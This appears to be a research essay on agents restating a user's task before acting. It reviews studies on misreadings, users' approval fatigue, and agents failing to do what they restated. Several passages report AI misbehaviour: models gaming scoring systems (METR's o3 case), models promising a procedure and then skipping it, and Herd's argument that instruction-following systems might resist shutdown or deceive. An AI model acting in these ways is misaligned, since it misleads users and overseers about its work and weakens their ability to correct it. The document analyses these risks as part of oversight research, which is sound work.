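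Before opening the spreadsheet, an agent could honestly write "I will add a row for Yann LeCun with his Google Scholar data", and the user would have no reason to object. But the agent has not yet seen the choices that will determine whether the row is right. Its restatement could cover more of them if it first read the spreadsheet and the web page without changing anything. Some choices will still come up later, when the agent finds a missing value or two profiles with the same name.

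### How much failure comes from unclear requests

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also measured how much agents improve with clearer instructions. They used OSWorld, a collection of desktop computer tasks, and ran each task three times. A model then rewrote the instructions to make the requirements explicit, which it could do because it had seen the program that grades the results. People made some corrections.

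In two further conditions, agents started with the original instructions and could retry up to five times after a failure. In one, they learned only that they had failed, while in the other, a simulated user told them what was wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in all three runs.

| Agent | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries, told what was wrong |
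|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 49.6 | 63.4 |

With the original instructions, GPT-5 failed at least once on 54.6 per cent of the tasks. Clarification reduced this to 42.4 per cent, a relative fall of about a fifth. The relative fall was about a sixth for Claude and only 4 per cent for Kimi. Most of the unreliability had other causes, such as agents choosing a fragile method or making mistakes along the way.

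This is a rough upper limit on what a restatement check could achieve on these tasks before work begins. The rewriting model had the marking program to guide it, whereas a user has to notice and correct each misreading unaided. Some of the clarifications also concerned exact file names and formats, which matter more to a marking program than to a person. But a manager's hurried message is probably less clear than the OSWorld instructions, which were written for a test with a definite right answer, so misreadings could account for a larger share of the failures in an office.

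Agents improved by a further 3.8 to 13.8 points when the simulated user explained what was wrong with a failed attempt instead of only reporting that it had failed. The explanations covered ordinary mistakes as well as unclear instructions, so the gain can't all be attributed to corrected misreadings. It is consistent with the spreadsheet example, in which the most useful clarification may come after the agent has begun. For a task that the agent can undo, a second restatement partway through could be more useful than a longer one at the start.

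### Trials with people

Researchers do not yet appear to have published a controlled trial of the whole check. Such a trial would have a language model restate an instruction, then compare users who could correct the restatement before the model acted with users who could not. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with 180 people, but it tested clarifying questions rather than restatements.

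In *Who's That Player?*, a small study by Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026), sixteen people watched reconstructed football matches in a virtual reality headset and asked questions aloud, such as "Who passed it?" The system spoke its answers throughout, and for half of the session it also displayed its interpretation, for instance by putting a badge over the player it took the question to be about. In some trials, the researchers steered the system towards a plausible but wrong interpretation.

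The display made the system's assumptions easier to see. People rated how easily they could tell which player the system was referring to at an average of 5.9 out of 7 with the display, compared with 4.7 when they only heard the answer. The ratings for identifying the moment of the match were 6.3 and 4.7. People did not find it significantly easier to tell what had gone wrong. Because the comparison was with speech alone, some of the benefit may have come simply from having pictures.

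The display could mislead users because it depended on GPT-4o recognising what kind of ambiguity a question contained. GPT-4o did this correctly for 86.5 per cent of 215 test questions. If GPT-4o mistook a question about time for one about players, the system might show badges when the user needed a timeline.

Lee and colleagues' system showed its interpretation with its answer rather than before it, so after a misreading the user only had to ask another question. Even so, participants corrected the system in just 38 per cent of the trials in which it displayed a wrong interpretation. To correct it, they had to put into words exactly which player, moment or statistic they meant. Lee and colleagues suggest that people would correct the system more often if they could tap the right one.

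## Whether users notice a wrong restatement

When an agent writes "I will permanently delete every customer with no purchase in the past three years", its misreading is visible, but the manager still has to notice it. The probability that the manager notices is n, the second part of the catch rate. In experiments on similar checks, this probability ranged from about one in eight to three in four, depending on what people saw and how often they had to check.

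### Trust in flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan before acting. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and did six everyday tasks in a simulation. The study separately varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and change each action as the agent carried it out, giving four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result, so they had a reason to look carefully.

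For each task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and the researchers rated the plan from 1 to 5. Their calibrated trust score was 1 if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the lowest and highest group averages for each task, and how often the agent got the task right without the user's help.

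| Task | Agent's plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results without user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

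Participants trusted nearly every plan, which makes them seem good at recognising sound plans and bad at recognising flawed ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit, everyone judged the same plans, so the scores show how many people trusted each one. On average, about 87 per cent of people in these groups trusted a plan, whether it was flawed or sound, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

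Some of that trust was reasonable, because the agent usually got the credit card payment right despite an imperfect plan. The currency task is a clearer failure. The user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. The plan never worked unless someone edited it, yet 80 to 89 per cent of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. A tutorial had explained the rule about steps, but the rule was technical, and a manager may be better at noticing that a restatement says "delete" when they meant "merge".

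Editing helped slightly with the currency plan. Its average rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one group and 2.4 in the other, and the agent then made both exchanges correctly 10 to 13 per cent of the time. But people also changed plans that were already correct. The alarm plan's rating fell from a perfect 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the average over all six tasks fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so they were not simply accepting what they were shown. They also found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plans. In a restatement check, the equivalent would be a user "correcting" an accurate restatement and introducing a mistake.

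Checking individual actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It got the trip right 3 to 6 per cent of the time when nobody checked its actions, and 22 to 23 per cent when a participant did. Most participants still let the agent go ahead with the wrong itinerary after seeing it.

### Repairing wrong queries

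Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, asked 26 people to fix database queries that AI models had got wrong. Participants fixed 55 per cent when they edited the queries unaided, 56 per cent with a tool that explained each query step by step, 60 per cent with diagrams and 53 per cent with a chatbot. The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82).

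The study tests repair more than detection, because it counted only successful repairs. Someone who saw that a query used the wrong column but couldn't correct it scored the same as someone who saw nothing. Every query was wrong, so the study also couldn't measure how well people tell wrong queries from right ones. Most participants said the step-by-step explanations helped them find errors, but half thought the explanations were no use for fixing them. The tool let people replace a wrong name from a menu but not add a missing clause.

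Ning and colleagues may also have missed a benefit because they counted a task as unaided whenever the participant ignored the tool on offer. Experts used the step-by-step tool only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for novices, so the unaided results came disproportionately from people who needed less help. Correcting a restatement is also easier for a manager than making corrections was for these participants, since saying "no, merge them" takes no technical skill.

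Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, studied 20 people who knew SQL and so could read the queries they were checking. Half used a commercial tool, based on GPT-4o, that wrote queries for them to inspect and edit, and the other half wrote their own. Those with the tool took 31 per cent less time per query but got 46 per cent of the answers right, compared with 64 per cent for the others. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the tool kept timing out.

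Of the 65 wrong answers in the group with the tool, 34 came from queries that ran without an error and returned a believable result. One task asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21.

Eleven participants thought aloud clearly enough for the researchers to analyse what they said. In the group with the tool, people got 57 per cent of tasks right when they had made a satisfied remark and 38 per cent when they hadn't, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.43). In the other group, the figures were 65 and 67 per cent. Expressions of confusion were more informative. People using the tool got 31 per cent right when they had sounded confused and 67 per cent when they hadn't. Only four of the eleven had used the tool, and some of the satisfied remarks were about intermediate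 steps. Still, a manager's reply of "looks good" is little evidence that a restatement is right.

### Why people miss errors

#### Fluent text looks competent

He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they were plausible. The plans were clearly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left them alone because "they looked fine". The experiment had no group that read the same plans in clumsier wording, so this explanation is likely but untested.

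There is better evidence that presentation can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when reviewing lists and summaries of what an agent had done. A redesigned display, which put green check marks beside the requirements the system considered met, increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers think check marks beside unmet requirements may have added to this false confidence. A restatement laid out as a list of checked requirements could have the same effect.

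#### Readers supply their own meaning

A manager who reads the restatement "I will clean up the old records" can take it to mean whatever they already had in mind, much as an air traffic controller can hear the number they expect when a pilot reads back the wrong one.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked people to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which would have resulted in something the user had forbidden. People who saw only a short description approved 55 per cent of the forbidden requests. Another group, who also saw the exact details of each action, such as the file and the recipient, approved 43.3 per cent. With a vague description, people can assume that the agent will send the file they have in mind. Each group had only 20 people, and the detailed version also gave them more facts, so the study doesn't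 isolate the effect of wording.

#### Some omissions leave no gap

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 regular users of AI agents judge whether an agent had completed a task correctly. Every run contained an error. People judged 7 of 23 runs correctly (30 per cent) when they had only the chat and the agent's output, and 15 of 23 (65 per cent) when they also had a diagram of the agent's steps.

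Two of the errors were omissions. In one task, the agent was supposed to put fiction and non-fiction books on separate sheets, but the prompt never mentioned the non-fiction sheet. Four of the six people without the diagram noticed, as did all five with it. In the other, the agent was supposed to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet, but it didn't filter out the old ones. None of the five people without the diagram noticed, and only two of the six with it did.

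An omission can be hard to notice when what remains looks complete. Anyone expecting three sheets in a spreadsheet can see that one is missing, but a spreadsheet without a requested filter still looks finished. Similarly, if a manager wants to keep inactive customers who have unpaid invoices, "I will delete all inactive customers" leaves out that exception but still reads as a complete plan.

Some other errors were at least as hard to find as omissions. When a prompt mixed up where two groups of articles should go, one of six people noticed without the diagram, and five of six noticed with it. These numbers are very small, and participants were reviewing finished work, whereas someone reading a restatement has no output to inspect.

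### How approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of its plans.

Users who approve nearly every request may still be reading carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97 per cent. To find out whether people are reading, researchers have to plant an error. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, once in each session, replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

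The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But the decline over a session fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

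Hossain's participants did much better with the short descriptions, refusing 45 per cent of the forbidden requests. Among the many differences between the two studies, the proportion of bad requests is especially relevant. Half of Hossain's requests were forbidden, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Someone whose agent usually understands them likewise sees mostly correct restatements. As models improve, users will see fewer wrong restatements and may become worse at noticing them.

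Attention may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. Reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of the code in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in their first reviews to 0.79 in their last. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects did not rise.

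The drop in comments suggests that reviewers were reading less closely. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality directly, and the agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have had good reason to relax. Reviews also took longer to arrive, a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, perhaps because reviewers had more work waiting.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving requests because they are tired or need to keep moving, even if they don't trust the agent more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users more often let the agent work without approval, but also interrupted it more often. Relying on interruption is sensible if the user can stop a mistake partway through, but not if the agent can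 delete customer records in a second.

Many people stop reading approval requests, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

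A restatement is more like a plan than a request to run a command. It describes the task in the user's terms and can appear once, before the work starts. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want more detail, and Anthropic doesn't report how many flawed plans users accepted, so the figure is compatible with the poor results that He and colleagues found.

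### Making errors easier to notice

#### Consequences and numbers

The best test of what to show users is an experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Eighty volunteers, divided into four groups, each made 12 decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has a harmless name, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

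| What people saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

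The last version quoted the user's original limits word for word. Just above the buttons, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reader had to work out that this broke the rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell further, from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent, when the same facts were arranged differently, but that drop could be chance. After adjustment, the estimated difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The arrangement also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, as each group approved 7 of 30.

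People who saw more also refused more requests that they should have approved. These mistaken refusals hardly matter when half of all requests are forbidden, but they do matter when few are. If 5 in every 100 requests were forbidden and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the last version would stop about 1.5 more forbidden requests than the short description for every 100 requests made, but would also block about 5.5 more permitted ones.

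A statement of consequences for the manager might be "This will delete 4,212 customers, 37 of whom have unpaid invoices." The total is useful only if the manager has some idea of what it should be. A manager who thinks there are about 300 duplicates would question 4,212 deletions, whereas the people counting authors named Adam had no reason to find 39 suspicious.

#### Differences first

A restatement usually repeats much of the instruction, and the user will agree with those parts. The agent could begin with what it has added or made more specific: the deletion, the three-year limit and the choice of database. It could leave the Friday deadline until last. None of these experiments tested that order directly. The closest evidence is Hossain's comparison of the full log with the rearranged version. People decided about five seconds faster when the relevant facts were together.

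The agent can list only the differences it has noticed, but showing the manager's own words next to the restatement gives the manager a chance to find the others. In Wu and colleagues' study, people who checked only the agent's output judged 1 of 10 runs correctly, while those who also compared it with other evidence judged 17 of 23 correctly. Careful people may be more likely to make such comparisons, so comparing may not explain the whole difference.

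#### A choice instead of approval

A user can approve a restatement without reading it, but has to read at least part of a question such as "Delete the inactive customers, or merge the duplicates?" to answer it sensibly. People can answer such questions fairly well; their success rate with descriptions of database queries was 78.4 per cent.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea for permissions. Its system offers choices such as which files an agent may attach to an email and who may receive them, instead of "Allow once" or "Always allow". The study's 16 participants gave limited permanent permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave blanket ones in the ordinary version, and 15 of them preferred the new system. This shows that people will use more specific options, but not that they notice more mistakes. People could also get into the habit of choosing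 the first option, so the agent should vary the order.

#### Fewer approvals

If attention falls with every request, that is another reason to save confirmations for actions that could do serious harm, as Brennan and Bansal et al. advise. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. An automated check can handle many other actions, and Anthropic's caught far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did. But it is designed to stop destructive or unauthorised actions, and it has no more information than the agent about what the manager meant by "old".

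Users can also write rules in advance about what an agent may do without asking. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that this made people less safe. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task called for) than those who approved or refused actions as they came up. When the agent did ask the rule-writers about an overreaching action, they approved it 66.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.3 per cent in the other group. This second comparison isn't a fair test of attention, because the rules had already dealt with some actions and the rest may have been harder to judge. But the first result suggests a risk in telling an agent not to ask about routine clean-ups, because deleting the wrong customers may look like one.

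## Whether the model then does what it restated

Suppose the manager notices that the agent is about to delete inactive customers and replies, "No, merge the duplicates from before 2015, and delete nobody." The agent restates the corrected task accurately. The correction helps only if the agent then acts on it, and the probability that it does is f, the last part of the catch rate.

An agent can also describe a task correctly the first time and then do something else. That failure is not a misreading, so the catch rate doesn't count it, but it can do the same damage to the customer records. In He and colleagues' experiment on plans, the agent had a sound plan for 717 tasks and got a wrong result in 235 of them.

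An agent may fail to do what it restated because it can't apply the instruction, because it does something else despite being able to apply it, or because it loses track of the task during a long job. The remedy depends on the cause. An agent that can't apply a rule needs a simpler rule or a better tool, while one that has lost track may only need a reminder.

### Explaining a task without being able to do it

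GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but when asked to write in one, it produced words that did not rhyme. It then recognised that they did not rhyme. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this kind of failure after the fake villages that supposedly hid the poverty of the Russian countryside.

They argue that a definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A model can give the right definition and still make mistakes that nobody with that definition would make. Teach-back relies on the link between what people say and what they do, which is unreliable even in people, as with the caregivers who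 stated a dose correctly but measured it wrongly.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to write an example that met certain conditions, or edit one. When they had to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time. This corresponds to an error score of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means being wrong half the time, as with guessing.

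These models are old, and writing a sonnet is very different from merging records. The researchers judged that people who understood the concepts would not have made such mistakes, but they did not give people the same tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter test, crediting a model with understanding a concept only if it defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. This made only a modest difference to how well the models did on ten further examples. So if an agent decides case by case whether "R. Lind" and "Rosa Lind" are the same customer, a few correct examples in its restatement are weak evidence about its other decisions. A database query is safer because the software applies the same rule to every record.

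### Knowing what to do and doing something else

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared the tools models judged necessary with the tools they used. In one run, a model had to say which tools a task required without carrying it out. In another, it did the task, choosing tools freely, while the researchers recorded which ones it used. For example, a model asked for the capital of France and today's weather there should look up only the weather.

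The researchers took the percentage of tasks in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Tasks | Right judgement, wrong action | Wrong judgement, right action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B without reasoning | Always need tools | 43.87 | 1.29 | 42.58 |
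| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Always need tools | 4.31 | 2.35 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (with reasoning) | Always need tools | 45.48 | 0.97 | 44.51 |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | Need tools for some parts | 73.64 | 1.09 | 72.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Need no tools | 41.96 | 8.29 | 33.67 |

On tasks that always need tools, reasoning almost closed the gap between how often Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, judged correctly and how often it also acted correctly. But DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, and its gap on the same tasks was as large as Qwen's without reasoning. On tasks that needed tools for only some parts, GPT-5 judged correctly 82 per cent of the time but both judged and acted correctly only 8 per cent of the time, a gap of 74 points. The newer GPT-5.5 had a gap of 56 points on those tasks.

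A model can choose the wrong tools and still complete the task. GPT-5.5 used the right tools in only 15 per cent of the mixed tasks but completed 85 per cent of them. An unnecessary lookup, such as searching for the capital of France, wastes a few seconds, but an unnecessary action matters much more if the manager has told the agent to delete nobody. A small gap can also be misleading, because it is the difference between the rates of two kinds of inconsistency. On the mixed tasks, Qwen3-235B with reasoning had a gap of −9 points, but it got both the judgement and the action wrong 80 per cent of the time.

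#### Inside one decision

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied single decisions in more detail. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, move through a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction but went that way anyway.

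Three cases are weak evidence, but a larger count is consistent with them. The researchers tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned, and asked it six questions about its situation along the way. Its preference changed from a good move to a poor one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all six answers stayed correct.

They also estimated the gap from the model's internal activity. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from that activity where the model "believed" it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each square. The belief-action gap is what the model gives up by its choice:

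gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both values are averages over the squares where the model might believe itself to be. The gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The probes located the model correctly 34.8 per cent of the time before it reasoned and only 13.1 per cent afterwards, so a clearer picture of the grid does not explain the improvement. The estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted which of four moves the model would make 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it.

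Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in three open models of comparable or somewhat larger size. The models played games with hidden information, such as a simple form of poker. They would have got better results in about 95 per cent of games if they had chosen the best action given the beliefs that probes could read from them.

Both studies are also relevant to how an agent should use an approved restatement. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a claim into the model's reasoning that its second choice was correct, the model always switched if it had been less than 70 per cent sure of its first choice, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time even when it had been at least 95 per cent sure. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6 per cent of the time. In the games, models followed beliefs written in the prompt more closely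 than those the probes found, though they did not consistently win more.

Text in the model's input can therefore strongly influence its actions, so it makes sense to keep the approved restatement there when the agent acts. But if the agent later reads a document that recommends something else, it may follow the document instead.

### Agreeing to a procedure and not following it

Sometimes the user cares how the agent works as well as what it produces. An auditor may want an agent to open every file individually, because a summary of the whole batch could miss something. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on six models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Small 24B. The models were given 50 files, and they also had a tool that could process them all at once.

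In all ten attempts at the default version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files one by one but did not do so. The other models, with ten attempts each, never read them one by one either. These models are at least a generation behind the current ones.

The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Shin describes the default version with the phrase "check these files". In a version with the phrase "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini followed the procedure every time, while GPT-4o still never did. The main result therefore applies to a weakly worded instruction and does not show that models generally ignore procedures. An agent's restatement might work better if it named the shortcut to avoid ("I will not use the batch tool"), although Shin did not test this.

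The models followed some procedures far more often than others. They recorded a reason for each decision, when told to, 97 per cent of the time, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4 per cent of the time, even though no batch tool was available as a shortcut. Shin's explanation is that training rewards the text a model produces, and that written reasons improve the text while masking does not. Shin also claims to prove that such training makes a gap between promise and action inevitable. The proof shows that a model could earn the same reward while serving the user better, but not that training must lead to the worse behaviour.

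The most encouraging result is that a single correction made the models follow the procedure in all 30 sessions. But a user who reads "Yes, I will read each file individually" has no reason to correct the model.

#### Whether a reader of the text could tell

Shin claims that nobody, human or machine, could reliably detect the gap from the model's text alone. Let Y be the text, and let B be 1 if the model followed the procedure and 0 if it did not. The best estimate of B from the text is E[B | Y], and what the estimate leaves over is

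D = B − E[B | Y]

The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a reader cannot extract information that a text does not contain. Shin also assumes that D is statistically independent of Y, so no reading of the text gives any information about D.

That assumption is very strong. When B can only be 1 or 0, it holds only if the text either gives no information about whether the model followed the procedure or makes it certain, so the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. Suppose models follow the procedure in 80 per cent of the sessions that end with a detailed report and in 20 per cent of those that end with a vague one. After a detailed report, D is either 0.2 or −0.8. After a vague one, it is either 0.8 or −0.2. D then depends on the text, so the assumption fails, and a reader who judges by the amount of detail will be right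 80 per cent of the time.

Shin's own data suggest that the text contains some information. Nine people read the text from 29 pairs of sessions and sorted the pairs into three categories. The majority did not recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. But language models given the same material averaged 40 to 53 per cent correct, and the best got 60 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

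An agent's promise doesn't establish what it will do, because two agents can write the same promise and then act differently. A tool log can show what an agent did, because the software that runs the agent's commands produces the log separately from the agent's account. Shin reports that automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95 per cent accurate. The log is only reliable evidence if it matches what the software actually ran, which is not always the case.

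### Drifting from the task

In a long job, file contents, search results and error messages pile up after the approved restatement. Shin cites earlier research in which models made less use of information in the middle of a long text than at its beginning or end, and another study in which coding agents increasingly broke the rules in their standing instructions.

Sobotka and colleagues found a related problem in repeated games, where the models' internal estimates of their opponent drifted further from what the evidence supported as a game went on. The estimates also gave extra weight to the first and most recent moves. A game against one opponent is much simpler than office work, and none of these studies measured how often an agent loses track of a restatement that a user has approved. The evidence for this kind of failure is thinner than for the other two.

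Repeating an instruction may help a model follow it. In one of Shin's experiments, models followed an instruction 26 per cent of the time when it appeared only in a tool's description, and 65 per cent of the time when Shin repeated it. An agent could reread the approved restatement before each step it can't undo.

### When the model knows what the user wants

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models sometimes exploited the system that scored their work. In one task, a model that was supposed to write a fast program instead found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already calculated. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 about this kind of cheating, the model acknowledged that the user had not wanted it.

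A restatement check could not have caught this, because it only compares the model's description of the task with the user's. If asked to restate the task, o3 could truthfully have written, "You want a program that gives the right answer as fast as possible." The user would have approved this as matching their intent, and the model could still have cheated.

The same limit applies whether the model takes a shortcut, pursues a high score or deliberately deceives the user. As models get better at understanding people, misreadings should become rarer, and failures of this kind could make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

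### "Do what I mean and check"

Some researchers have proposed a version of the check for AI systems far more capable than today's. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), calls this "do what I mean and check". The system's main goal would be to follow the instructions of the person in charge, as that person meant them, rather than to act on its own view of what is good for humanity. Before doing anything major, it would predict the consequences and ask whether they were acceptable. Herd compares it to a good employee who, when first asked for a report, says which report they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish.

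Instruction-following is attractive because developers would not have to specify human values correctly at the first attempt. A person could stop the system, change its instructions, or tell it to be honest about its intentions. In the later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) still thinks this approach is easier than giving a system human values, but not as easy as it seemed before, and describes four problems with it.

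One problem is that a system whose strongest goal is to complete its latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that instruction. Developers could make future instructions more important than the current one, but a system that has been shut down can't follow future instructions, so it might resist being shut down. Herd suggests ranking the goals, with shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. Herd admits this feels like a clumsy hack, but points out that current models can already rank several goals fairly well.

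It is also unclear whom the system should obey when the people in charge disagree, or when someone impersonates them or tricks the system into accepting forbidden requests. Even a perfectly obedient system would carry out foolish or malicious instructions, which becomes more dangerous as more people control such systems. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, and these goals can conflict with following instructions. A system that remembers its own conclusions about how to interpret its goals could change in ways that are hard to predict.

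A reader who commented on Herd's post argued that the approach does not protect people other than the user. The reader said that as systems become more capable, developers will not be able to list and forbid every way to cause harm. The system would have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires understanding human values and being able to apply them. Herd replied that developers might well combine the two approaches, and that suspicious requests could get further review. But Herd expects developers to keep obedience dominant, because they would not want to lose the ability to correct the system.

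Herd thinks it would probably be better to make corrigibility (roughly, a system's willingness to let people correct it) the system's only goal, as another researcher, Max Harms, proposes. Herd says this avoids the problems of resisting correction and conflicting goals, but not the problems of deciding whom to obey and bad instructions. Herd focuses on instruction-following because developers are already close to doing it.

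METR's finding leads to a more basic objection, that "do what I mean and check" works only if the system has that goal. A system without it could restate the instruction just as well, ask the same polite questions and then act differently. Herd accepts that a deceptive system remains possible, and expects such a system to help with its own correction only to the extent that it already follows instructions. Users of present-day agents should therefore check what an agent does as well as what it says.

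### Comparing the actions with the agreed task

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes InferAct, a system that checks an agent's actions before it takes a critical step, such as clicking "Buy Now". A language model that hasn't seen the user's request first back-translates the whole series of actions so far into the task the agent seems to be carrying out. The model then sees the request and judges whether completing that task would also fulfil it. If not, and if the agent doesn't seem to be partway to fulfilling the request, InferAct alerts the user.

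In one example, the user wanted 66-by-66-inch blackout shades, but the agent had selected custom-sized ones. Of the methods compared, only InferAct detected the difference.

Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on online shopping, questions that required searching, and simulated household chores, using three different models as detectors. InferAct did better than the alternatives, such as asking a model whether the agent's work was correct, in eight of the nine combinations of task and detector. Judging by the published scores, about 71 per cent of the alerts with GPT-4-Turbo as the detector were justified in the shopping test, but only 44 per cent in the household test. Some false alarms came from excessive caution. For example, after the agent had correctly heated an apple, GPT-4-Turbo suggested that the apple might have needed slicing first.

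In a further experiment, the agent could try again after an alert, over three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo played the user. It had the right answer and explained what was wrong, but could review at most half of the tasks in each round. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed successfully.

| Task | First attempt | With InferAct | With the user reviewing every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 30.0 | 47.7 | 57.0 |
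| Answering questions | 57.3 | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| Household chores | 64.9 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

InferAct therefore achieved between 58 and 90 per cent of the improvement from reviewing everything, with at most half as many reviews. Real users would probably gain less, because they don't have the right answer in front of them and can overlook mistakes. The models are also old, and the researchers chose the critical actions by hand, which would be difficult to do when an agent can do almost anything on a computer.

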